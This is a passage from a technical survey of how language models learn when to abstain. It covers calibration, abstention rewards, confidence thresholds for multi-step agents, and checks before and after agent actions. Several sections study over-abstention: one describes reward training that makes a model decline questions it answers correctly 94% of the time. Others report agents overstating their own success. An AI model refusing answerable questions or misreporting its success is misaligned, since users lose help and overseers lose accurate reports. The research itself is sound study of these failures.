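Early methods changed the fine-tuning examples to reflect which questions the model got wrong. In the main method of *R-Tuning* (2023), each example contains the correct answer followed by a statement that the model is sure or unsure. Because the correct answer is always included, the model can also learn facts it lacked. A variant trains the model to refuse outright, in words such as "I do not know".

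In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used "I don't know" labels as a baseline. They sampled 256 responses to each training question, and if none was right, they made "I don't know" the target answer. These labels mark only questions that the model almost never gets right. A question that it gets right 2% of the time would keep its original target answer in more than 99% of cases, although abstaining would be the better choice under most payoffs. The labels also describe the model before fine-tuning, so they go out of date as it learns.

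TruthRL itself uses reinforcement learning. A correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, which gives a threshold of 0.5. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model respond to the same question several times and compares each reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know". TruthRL's rewards give the abstention an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1. If everything except a correct answer earned −1, the two would tie and the model would not learn to prefer abstaining. In a group with one correct answer and one abstention, TruthRL's rewards give the abstention an advantage of −1. The same reward therefore favours abstaining on questions the model gets wrong and answering those it gets right.

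The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47.1% |
| "I don't know" labels | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 40.6% |
| Reward for accuracy only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 39.6% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 25.5% |

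Wei and colleagues attribute TruthRL's improvement mainly to the model better recognizing what it does and doesn't know, though they also report more accurate responses. The share of questions the model answered correctly rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, even though it answered fewer questions. Abstaining can't add right answers, so part of the improvement must have come from a better solver.

### Separating better answers from better abstention

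Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, derived an identity that separates the two improvements. A starting model answers all N questions and gets a share r0 of them wrong. After training or the addition of a threshold, the system answers only a share c. Compared with the starting model, it may have corrected some wrong answers, spoiled some right ones and withheld some wrong ones:

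errors after = errors before − (corrected − spoiled) − wrong answers withheld

Dividing by cN, the number of answers given, turns the left side into the selective risk:

r(c) = r0/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis

G_ans is the net number of corrections divided by the number of answers given. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong. The factor (1 − c)/c changes the denominator of G_dis from withheld questions to answered ones, because the risk is a share of answered questions.

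Suppose the starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and the system withholds 50 answers, including 35 of the wrong ones. Then r0 = 0.4, c = 0.5 and G_dis = 35/50 = 0.7. Without corrections, the risk is 0.8 − 0 − 0.7 = 0.1, or 5 errors in 50 answers. If training also makes four net corrections among the remaining answers, G_ans is 4/50 = 0.08 and the risk falls to 2%, or one error in 50.

Zhang and colleagues used the identity to compare TruthRL with external thresholds on the same starting models. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on factual questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. The models had to answer from memory. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset at matched coverage.

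| Method | G_ans | G_dis |
|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 5.1% | 84.3% |
| Threshold on token probabilities | 0% | 59.5% |
| Threshold on P(True) | about 0% | 74.8% |
| Threshold on semantic entropy | about 0% | 84.6% |

TruthRL withheld wrong answers much more precisely than a threshold on token probabilities, but no more precisely than a threshold on semantic entropy. Its remaining advantage came from better answers.

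The identity is exact, but G_dis can understate a trained model's discrimination because it counts the starting model's errors, some of which training may have corrected. Suppose training corrects 10 of the 40 wrong answers in the example, and the model withholds 50 questions, including all 30 that it still gets wrong. It makes no errors, so its abstentions couldn't be better, but G_dis is only 60%. A perfect estimator on the starting model would withhold all 40 wrong answers and reach 80%. TruthRL may therefore discriminate somewhat better than its 84.3% suggests. A more direct test would apply the external threshold to an equally well-trained solver.

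### Training for accuracy first

Zhang and colleagues call this approach Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select, or TAPS. In the first stage, GRPO trains the model with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. In the second, an external threshold determines which of the trained model's answers are given. The best estimator overall was a probe fitted to the hidden states of the newly trained model.

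They compared TAPS with R-Tuning, with TruthRL at three rewards for abstaining, and with *UCPO* (2026), which calculates the advantage of an abstention separately and adjusts it during training. All methods started from the same models and used the same training data. The table gives the selective risk at matched coverage, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Rival method | Rival's risk | Starting model with probe | TAPS with semantic entropy | TAPS with probe |
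|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention +0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse on average than the starting model with a probe, even though that model had no extra training as a solver. Adding accuracy training to an external threshold lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.55 percentage points on average.

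The result against TruthRL is closer, with TAPS clearly ahead on one model and roughly level on the other two. TAPS with a probe had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk averaged 1.49 points lower across all 27. It had the lower risk in all nine comparisons on Qwen3-8B, by an average of 5.05 points, but in only 8 of the 18 on the two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On those two models together, TAPS's average risk was 0.30 points higher than TruthRL's with the probe and 0.94 points higher with semantic entropy. The three versions of TruthRL also answered similar shares of the same questions, so the results are weaker evidence than 27 independent comparisons would be.

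The larger practical difference is control over coverage. Raising TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 should raise its threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 and make it answer far fewer questions. But coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three versions in eight of the nine combinations. On PopQA, Qwen2.5-7B answered 23.2% of questions with the higher reward and 19.5% with the lower one.

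This can make a trained model score lower than always abstaining would, even on the payoffs it was trained with. With a reward of +0.5 for abstaining, Qwen2.5-7B answered 47% of Natural Questions and got 37.7% of those answers wrong. That works out to about 0.38 per question, compared with 0.50 for always abstaining. With TAPS, the designer could raise the threshold without retraining.

A designer can also add a threshold to a model that already abstains. Zhang and colleagues fitted a probe to the answers TruthRL gave on Qwen3-8B. On two of the three datasets, this combination matched and sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage, but TAPS did better near TruthRL's original coverage. The combination can only lower coverage, because the model produces no candidate answer for the questions it abstains on.

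### What accuracy training does to confidence

Accuracy training raised the share of right answers in all nine combinations, by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points. The AUROC of the confidence estimates mostly changed little on the two Qwen models, but on Llama-3.1-8B it often fell sharply for token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy.

The reward is a likely explanation. Suppose a model gives answer A in 60% of its samples and answer B in 40%, and these percentages match each answer's chance of being right. A model rewarded for accuracy does best by always answering A. After enough training, all the samples agree and the token probability of A is close to 1, but A is still wrong 40% of the time. Semantic entropy is then zero, just as it would be for a question the model certainly knows.

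A probe doesn't depend on how varied the answers are. The hidden states may differ between a known answer and a guess even when the model would give the same words every time. Training can change how the hidden states represent that difference, so a designer has to refit the probe after each retraining, using labelled answers from the new model. Zhang and colleagues refitted the probe for each trained model, and its AUROC stayed comparatively stable.

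Accuracy training usually helped overall, even when the confidence signals became weaker. The area under the risk-coverage curve fell in 28 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and estimator. In many of these, the confidence ranking had become worse, but the extra right answers more than made up for the poorer selection.

### How abstention rewards can silence a model

An abstention reward can push a model much further than its payoffs justify. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analysed how this happens. Let p be the probability that the model answers instead of abstaining, and v the log-odds of p. Training usually includes an *anchor*, a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, where the log-odds were v0. For a single question, training changes v in proportion to

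p(1 − p) · [expected payoff of answering − β(v − v0)]

The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both the reward and the anchor. When the model almost never answers, p is near zero, so both have almost no effect. A model that answers once in a thousand attempts has little chance to learn that answering is rewarded.

If each question had its own v, this would only slow the learning, and the model would still learn to answer the right questions when the anchor is weak. But the questions share parameters. Suppose a wrong answer loses 4.5 points, and the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half. Answering a question from the first half gains 0.45 points on average, and answering one from the second loses 3.4. The losses are larger, so a shared parameter moves towards abstaining on everything. Once p has fallen to 0.001 for the questions worth answering,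 the force pulling it back up is only about 0.00045.

The average reward rises throughout this process from a large negative number towards 0, but it never exceeds the 0 that an agent would get by always abstaining. An engineer who watches only the reward curve, without comparing it to this baseline, would see steady improvement.

Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mixture of questions chosen so that answering everything would lose points. On 500 separate questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000, so training on the hard questions had made the model abstain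 on the easy ones.

A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed by step 10. It stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. At the end, its median probability of answering was 1.0, but the mean was 0.65. A designer would probably have stopped the run long before it recovered.

GRPO adds a second problem, because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can cancel out the size of the penalty. Suppose four of the five responses in a group abstain and earn 0. If the fifth is correct and earns 1, the mean is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.4, and its advantage is +2. If the fifth is wrong and loses 9, the mean is −1.8, the standard deviation is 3.6, and its advantage is −2. A penalty of 1 would also give −2. When answers are rare, the model therefore learns to answer when its confidence is above 0.5, instead of the 0.9 that the designer intended.

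The same arithmetic probably explains why the reward for abstaining had so little effect on TruthRL's coverage. In a group with four abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2 whether the reward for abstaining is +0.5 or −0.9. The preference for abstaining disappears only at −1, where abstentions and errors get the same reward. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, where coverage was nearly full at −1, dropped abruptly at −0.9, and changed little as the reward rose further.

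The collapse doesn't always happen. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided it because the penalty for an error was only 1 point and answering everything may not have lost points on its training data. The second explanation doesn't fit every later experiment. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that Qwen2.5-7B originally got about 80% of PopQA questions wrong, so answering everything would have lost points there. Yet with a reward of 0 for abstaining, TruthRL still answered 20% of the questions and got 71% of those right. The proof also assumes a particular form for the part of the model that chooses between answering and abstaining. In the live tests, the model had to make this choice with its first word, so models that decline in free text may behave differently.

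The proposed remedy is to remove abstention from training. During training, the model answers every question, states its confidence, and is rewarded for both accuracy and calibration. It abstains only in use, when its confidence falls below an external threshold. On the same mixture of questions, this raised the smaller model's coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The larger model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

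### One model for each penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) had more success with abstention rewards. They trained a separate model for each penalty λ, with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it preserves the size of the penalty.

The first test used logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth. With no penalty, Qwen3-1.7B got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, the error rate fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. Larger penalties brought the training closer to collapse. At a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, then returned to about 10% by step 300. At a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining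 on every puzzle.

The second test used competition maths problems and Qwen3.5-4B. Mohamadi and colleagues compared each specialist with a single model trained to state calibrated confidence. They applied an external threshold of λ / (1 + λ) to that confidence to decide whether to keep each answer. The last column shows the specialist's advantage in points per 100 problems.

| Penalty | Coverage, threshold | Risk, threshold | Coverage, specialist | Risk, specialist | Specialist's advantage |
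|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 11.3% | 99.9% | 11.4% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 94.7% | 7.8% | 93.9% | 6.7% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 86.7% | 6.7% | 91.8% | 6.6% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 86.7% | 6.7% | 87.0% | 6.0% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 45.3% | 5.7% | 65.6% | 4.2% | 18.6 |

At a penalty of 5, the two systems had almost the same coverage, but the specialist made fewer errors. At a penalty of 10, the specialist answered more problems and still had a lower error rate. More caution alone can't explain either result.

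But part of the 18.6-point gap comes from a badly placed threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.83 to 0.91 removed 38.2 right answers and 3.2 wrong ones per 100 problems. About 92% of the removed answers were right, which is just above the break-even point of 91% at a penalty of 10, so the system should have kept them. With the lower threshold, it would have scored about 23 points instead of 17, and the specialist, which scored about 35, would have led by only about 12.

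The external threshold could probably have done better still. It used the model's stated confidence without recalibration, and that confidence was evidently coarse, since thresholds of 0.67 and 0.83 accepted almost the same answers. A probe might have ranked the answers better. Mohamadi and colleagues also chose the best training checkpoints by the specialist's own payoffs, on the same problems they used for the final scores. Their comparison shows that abstention training can beat a plain threshold on stated confidence when errors are heavily penalized, but not that it would beat TAPS.

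A designer who uses specialists needs a new model whenever the penalty changes. To avoid this, Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, with the penalty stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the specialists. It behaved much like a model trained on the average penalty of 3.6. A model that ignores the penalty in its prompt can do no better than this, so training can easily converge on that behavior.

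Specialists can also work in sequence. The most cautious one answers first, and whenever one abstains, the problem goes to the next, less cautious one. With specialists for penalties of 10, 5, 2 and 1, the sequence got 88.5% of the maths problems right and 6.9% wrong, using 1.53 calls per problem on average. The specialist for a penalty of 1 alone got 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong with a single call, so the other three added little.

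### When joint training should win

In theory, if a two-stage system's probabilities are exact, joint training can't improve its decisions for a fixed solver, because Chow's rule already makes the best choice in every case. Mohamadi and colleagues acknowledge this and show that their specialists and a thresholded confidence would then make the same decisions. If every error has the same penalty, an ideal solver wouldn't need to know about abstention either, because the answer most likely to be right is the best candidate whatever the payoffs. Joint training can therefore help only if the estimator or the solver is limited.

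A limited estimator can lower an agent's score, as the 1,000 cases from the discussion of the decision rule show. The solver is right with probability 0.98 in 600 cases, 0.85 in 240 and 0.50 in 160, and the payoffs are (1, −8, 0). Suppose the estimator can output only two different values, so it must give two of the groups the same value. Merging the first two groups, whose probabilities are closest, and giving them their average of 0.943 produces the best Brier score. That average is above the threshold of 0.889, so the agent acts on both groups and scores 408. A model trained directly on the payoffs would merge the last two groups, abstain on both, and score 492. Both groupings are perfectly calibrated, but only the second separates the cases above the threshold from those below it.

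Mohamadi and colleagues support their method by citing the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice not to solve a more general problem than you need to, and this example fits that advice. The directly trained model loses its advantage when the problem changes. If the penalty fell to 4, acting on the middle group would gain 60 points. The first estimator would get this right without retraining, but the directly trained model would still abstain.

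A limited solver can perform better if its training takes into account which cases it will answer rather than abstain on. Suppose half of the cases are type A and half are type B, and training can produce one of two solvers.

| Solver | Right on A | Right on B | Overall accuracy | Score per 100 cases, (1, −8, 0) | Score per 100 cases, (1, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 60 |
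| Specialist | 98% | 50% | 74% | 41 | 48 |

The scores assume exact confidence and the best threshold. Training for accuracy would favor the generalist. Under the heavy penalty, the generalist is never reliable enough to act, so no external threshold can raise its score above 0. The specialist scores 41 by acting on A and abstaining on B. Under the mild penalty, the generalist scores higher. This agrees with the direction of Mohamadi and colleagues' results, in which the specialists gained most when errors were penalized most heavily. Those results don't show, however, whether the models gave up accuracy on some problems to gain it on others.

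Joint training can also save computation. An external threshold needs a finished answer to score, but a model that has learned to abstain can stop when a problem looks too long. In the logic puzzles, the models had a limit of 4,096 tokens, and their reasoning before they abstained often mentioned that the problem was taking too long. So the decision to abstain was partly a decision about where to use computation, which a confidence score for a finished answer doesn't measure.

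Researchers had the same debate over image classifiers and other simple models. Geifman and El-Yaniv expected joint training to work best, and in 2019 they built SelectiveNet, a network that learns to classify and to reject at the same time. According to Zhang and colleagues, Feng and colleagues (2023) later found that the benefit of such designs can come from a stronger classifier instead of a better way of rejecting. In that case, a designer could keep the jointly trained classifier and reject inputs with an ordinary confidence threshold.

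The same approach could recover some of the benefit of a specialised solver while keeping the external threshold. The designer would train several solvers, fit an estimator to each, and choose the pair that scores highest on labelled cases under the actual payoffs, rather than the most accurate solver. In the last table, this would select the specialist under the heavy penalty and the generalist under the mild one.

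## Agents that act in many steps

An agent that repairs a program or reorganises a company's files may take dozens of actions, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. If each of 50 steps is right with probability 0.99, and the steps are independent, the probability that all of them are right is

0.99^50 = 0.605

or about 61%. It falls below one half at 69 steps, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes. The same formula shows how reliable each step has to be. Under payoffs of (1, −8, 0) for the whole task, the agent needs a success probability of at least 0.889, so each of 50 equally reliable steps has to be right with probability 0.9976. A designer who applied the threshold of 0.889 to each step separately would make a serious mistake, because 50 steps at that level would all be right only 0.3% of the time.

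### Errors that spread and errors that agents repair

The steps in a real agent's run aren't independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed. It says runs tend to go either well or catastrophically wrong, for reasons that researchers can't yet reliably predict.

Differences in difficulty between runs can change how many finish without an error, even if the average accuracy per step stays the same. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps per run. In half of the runs every step is right, and in the other half each step is right with probability 0.98. The average accuracy is 99%, and 68% of runs finish without an error. If every step in every run were right with probability 0.99, only 61% would.

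Errors can also lead to more errors. An agent that misreads a file builds its later steps on the misreading, and its earlier mistakes stay in the text it reads before each new action. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this effect self-conditioning. Based on a manual review of failed runs, it estimates that something similar occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These figures are rough, because whether a step was correct is often a matter of judgement.

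Agents can notice and repair their mistakes. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered without help from 659 of 1,202 errors in desktop computer tasks (54.8%), but from only 66 of 201 errors in web tasks (32.8%). They usually recognised an error about one step after making it. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model tested on other tasks, repaired only 19% of its wrong steps and corrected every error in 14% of the runs that contained any.

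*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a simple model to show the value of repair. In the model, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails with probability 0.05 or becomes clean again with probability r. These values give the following results after 50 steps:

| Chance of repair per step (r) | Runs that haven't failed | Runs that are clean |
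|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 78% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 84% |

Halving the rate of new errors without adding any repair would raise the first figure only from 43% to 64%.

### Where to estimate confidence

A designer can have the agent estimate its confidence at four points in a task.

| Point | What the estimator scores | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | The chance of completing the task | Start if the expected gain covers the cost of the run |
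| Before each action | The chance that the action is right | Act if the score reaches that action's threshold, otherwise ask |
| Before irreversible actions only | The chance that a deletion, payment or message is right | Take other actions freely, and apply a strict threshold to these |
| On the finished result | The chance that the result is right | Deliver it if the score reaches the threshold, otherwise withhold it |

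These rules affect each other. Suppose a correct result earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, abstaining earns 0, and the computation for a run deducts 0.2 points. Without a later check, the agent should start if its chance of success, p, satisfies p − (1 − p) − 0.2 ≥ 0, so p must be at least 0.6. After the run, the 0.2 points are gone whether or not the agent delivers the result, so the threshold for delivering is 0.5. If a final check caught every error, a failed attempt would lose only 0.2 points, and the agent should start whenever p is at least 0.2.

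Estimating confidence before starting is quick and can work well on single questions. Yang and colleagues taught models to choose between solving a problem and delegating it, and tested this choice as a way to route maths problems. Qwen3-4B got 69% right alone, and a much larger model got 86%. When Qwen3-4B chose which problems to pass to the larger model, the pair got 80% right, compared with 72% when the same number were passed on at random. Each decision took 0.39 seconds on average.

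The estimator also has to match the solver. When Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B's judgement to route problems for the weaker Qwen3-1.7B, the system attempted too many. The share it attempted was 11 percentage points above the solver's accuracy, compared with 0.3 points when the solver used its own judgement. None of these problems required a long series of actions.

### Agents' forecasts of their own success

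Results are less encouraging on longer tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. In one version, it made the estimate before the attempt, after seeing the task and the existing code. In a second, it made the estimate after the attempt and also saw the proposed change, or patch. In a third, the prompt told it to look for bugs in the patch before estimating.

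| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. Seeing the patch didn't help them tell successes from failures and may have made them slightly worse, although the differences are too small to be certain with 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the task's difficulty. In one example, an estimator gave a 45% chance of success before the attempt because the agent would need to know an exact Chromium browser setting. After seeing a tidy patch, the estimator gave 82%, but the patch failed.

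The instruction to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, but each review cost about twice as much. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the scores of good and bad patches by almost the same amount, so ordinary recalibration would have worked better.

Estimates during the run were also poor predictors of success. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% at one quarter of the run to 17% at three quarters, but it fell in both successful and failed runs. Stopping the agent when its confidence dropped would therefore have ended many successful runs. When agents in *When to Intervene?* visibly recognised a desktop error, they repaired it within two more steps 73% of the time. If the next few actions are reversible, it may be better to let the agent continue briefly before interrupting it.

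### Reading a file and deleting a database

Actions in the same task can need very different thresholds. Suppose an agent is clearing out a company's old data and can ask an employee to confirm any action. In minutes of the employee's time, a right action loses nothing, a wrong one loses *L*, and a question takes *a*. The payoffs are (0, −*L*, −*a*), so the usual formula gives a threshold of 1 − *a*/*L*. The table assumes that a question takes 5 minutes.

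| Action | Loss if wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 1 minute | Below 0, so never ask |
| Delete a database that has a backup | 120 minutes | 0.958 |
| Delete a database that has no backup | 10,000 minutes | 0.9995 |

An agent that is 99% sure of each action should read the file and delete the backed-up database without asking. It should not simply delete the database that has no backup, because the expected loss is 100 minutes. Asking would take 5 minutes, but backing up the database first may be better. If the backup uses the equivalent of 3 minutes, backing up the database and deleting it has an expected loss of 3 + 0.01 × 120 = 4.2 minutes.

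A threshold of 0.9995 is also very hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.05%, a designer would need about 6,000 labelled deletions without a mistake. It is more practical for the agent to ask before every such action. The designer can list the irreversible actions in code and let the agent take the others without estimating confidence, which saves computation and reduces the number of questions.

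A weakness of this rule is that a harmless action can lead to a harmful one. If the agent reads the settings for the wrong server, it may later be highly confident about deleting the wrong database. The check before the deletion should therefore look up the database's name and recent use again. An estimator that only reads the agent's account of its work would probably repeat the mistake.

### Robots that ask for help

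*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early system for deciding when a robot should ask for help. It was designed for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, which are often ambiguous. For example, a person might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

At each step in KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then assigns a probability to each option, and the system keeps every option above a cut-off. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. With a cut-off of 0.2, the robot would ask if the options for the two bowls had probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30, but act if they had 0.85 and 0.10.

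The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for building sets that contain the right answer with a chosen probability. Ren and colleagues collected 400 scenarios in which they knew the right option. They set the cut-off so that the set would include the right option in the desired share of new scenarios, even if the model's probabilities were poorly calibrated.

For tasks with several steps, the cut-off was calibrated on whole runs. A run's score is the lowest probability that the model gave to the right option at any step. If this score is above the cut-off in 75% of runs, the right option is available at every step in those runs. Guaranteeing 75% for each step separately would be much weaker, because three independent steps would all succeed only 42% of the time.

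In one test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, only some of which appeared in the prompt. The target success rate was 75%. The main alternative to KnowNo, Simple Set, added options from most to least probable until their combined probability reached a chosen level. Ren and colleagues tuned that level so that Simple Set matched KnowNo's planning success in simulation, then ran each method 50 times on the robot.

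| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a question | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never ask | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo came close to its target, but it needed help at more than half of the steps. With a worse model, the robot has to ask for help even more often. In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, it asked in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L, the main model, and would have needed help in 86% with GPT-3.5.

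KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen plan. In the kitchen, 87% of the plans were right but only 76% of the tasks succeeded. *LBAP* (2024), which presents a later method that also considers whether an action is feasible, describes KnowNo as a basic baseline.

### Asking too often

Even a low rate of questions adds up over a long task. An agent that asks a question at 10% of its steps interrupts someone five times, on average, in a 50-step task. If each question takes 5 minutes to answer, the person spends 25 minutes on a task that might have taken 20 minutes to do by hand. Whether a question is worth asking depends on the value of the information it would bring.

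It also helps to know why the agent is unsure. An agent looking for "a shirt" may have low confidence because the shop has thousands of shirts or because the user hasn't mentioned a size. It needs to ask the user a question only in the second case. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore had agents give separate scores before each action for their confidence in the action and for how unclear the request was. Agents had to ask for clarification when the score for unclearness was at least 0.5.

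Matsnev tested this on shopping and household tasks, half of which were missing details. Averaged over five models, the two-number method identified unclear requests better than a single confidence score did, but the best threshold varied widely between models. On the household tasks, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp with a threshold of 0.25 asked about nearly all the unclear requests and roughly three quarters of the clear ones. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduced the needless questions to about a quarter of the clear requests without missing more of the unclear ones, and the share of tasks completed rose from 14% to 35%. At the same threshold, GPT-5.1 asked about only 4% of the unclear requests.

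The extra instructions may also distract the agent from its task. Average task success was 28.6% with a plain confidence request, 27.8% when the agent could also see its earlier estimates, and 27.0% with both numbers. Matsnev attributes the decline to asking for too much in one reply, much as Wu and colleagues explained the failure of their stepwise prompt. But with about 2,500 runs per method, the difference of 1.6 percentage points could be due to chance.

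Combining the confidence scores from many steps creates another problem. Multiplying them seems natural, because that is how independent probabilities combine, but longer runs then get lower scores almost automatically. On the household tasks, the product of GPT-5.1's scores predicted success with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96. When Matsnev replaced the scores with random numbers, the AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.94. Failed runs were presumably longer, so the product measured length more than confidence. (The published formula takes a geometric mean, which should remove most of this effect, so the calculation probably used the plain product.)

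### Checking before and after a repair

In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) describe a system at Google that runs checks before an agent starts fixing a bug and after it finishes, to spare programmers from reviewing bad patches. They tested it on 174 bugs that people had reported and programmers had already fixed. The agent attempted each bug 20 times, and 11% of the attempts succeeded.

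Before the agent starts, a small model reads the bug report and a short list of guidelines, such as whether the report describes the problem clearly. If the model gives the word "success" a probability below 0.5, the agent skips the bug. After an attempt, the system runs existing tests. A larger model then uses the bug report and the original code to describe what a correct fix should do. A second call compares the patch with that description and gives a verdict and a score.

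The table shows how many bugs were left after each set of filters and how often a remaining patch was right. The last two columns give the total score if a programmer reviews one patch for each remaining bug, with 1 point added for a right patch and 0.5 or 0.1 points subtracted for the time spent reviewing a wrong one.

| Filters | Bugs left | Patches right | Score, wrong patch −0.5 | Score, wrong patch −0.1 |
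|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | −57.5 | 4.2 |
| Check before starting | 39 | 21% | −7.2 | 5.1 |
| Plus verdict on the patch | 33 | 29% | −2.1 | 7.2 |
| Plus top quarter of patch scores | 25 | 35% | 0.6 | 7.1 |
| Plus top tenth of patch scores | 12 | 53% | 3.5 | 5.8 |

The strictest filter is best when reviews are expensive, but it discards too many good patches when they are not. The agent could fix 47 of the 174 bugs in at least one of its 20 attempts, but the published rates imply that the check before starting alone removed about 30 of those 47. The comparison covers only bugs that programmers had managed to fix, so it may overstate success on new ones.

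Using both checks worked better than using either alone, even though the patch reviewer also saw the bug report. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that seeing the patch can lead the reviewer to conclude that the attempt succeeded, which fits the results of Kaddour and colleagues. Access to the agent's reasoning may matter too. The reviewer accepted 64% of the bad patches when it read the agent's full record, compared with 28% when it read a description of the right fix instead.

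### Skipping steps in a multi-agent workflow

Some systems divide a task among several agents and have one check the others' work. Checking takes computation, and the checker can replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *Learning What to Skip*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a controller to decide which steps to skip. Their main workflow has a planner, two solvers, a verifier and a summarizer.

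The controller applies the familiar decision rule to a different estimate, the probability that skipping a step would leave the result at least as good as running it. It skips the step if that probability is above a threshold set on separate cases. Records of complete runs can't provide the training data because they don't show what would have happened without a step such as the verifier, so Xu and colleagues ran each task with all the steps and again with single steps removed.

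With Qwen2.5-7B, the controller saved between 8.6% and 31.2% of tokens in six tests, and only one task had a worse result than with the full workflow. The tests were fairly small, and even with no bad skips in 100 cases, the true rate of bad skips could still be about 3%.

Skipping the verifier was not always safe, even when the two solvers agreed. On one set of 100 programming tasks, always skipping it reduced the success rate from 63% to 61%. In both lost tasks, the solvers had written the same faulty code, which the verifier would have repaired. Xu and colleagues then allowed the controller to skip the verifier only if both programs passed the available tests. Otherwise, the controller ran the verifier and decided whether to skip the summarizer. The success rate returned to 63%, and the system still saved 31.2% of tokens.

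### Retrying until the check passes

When a result fails a confidence check, an agent can try again instead of abstaining, but the check loses much of its value if the agent retries until a result passes. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the solver gets 50 right 80% of the time and can never do the other 50. The estimator accepts 90% of right results and 10% of wrong ones, independently on each try.

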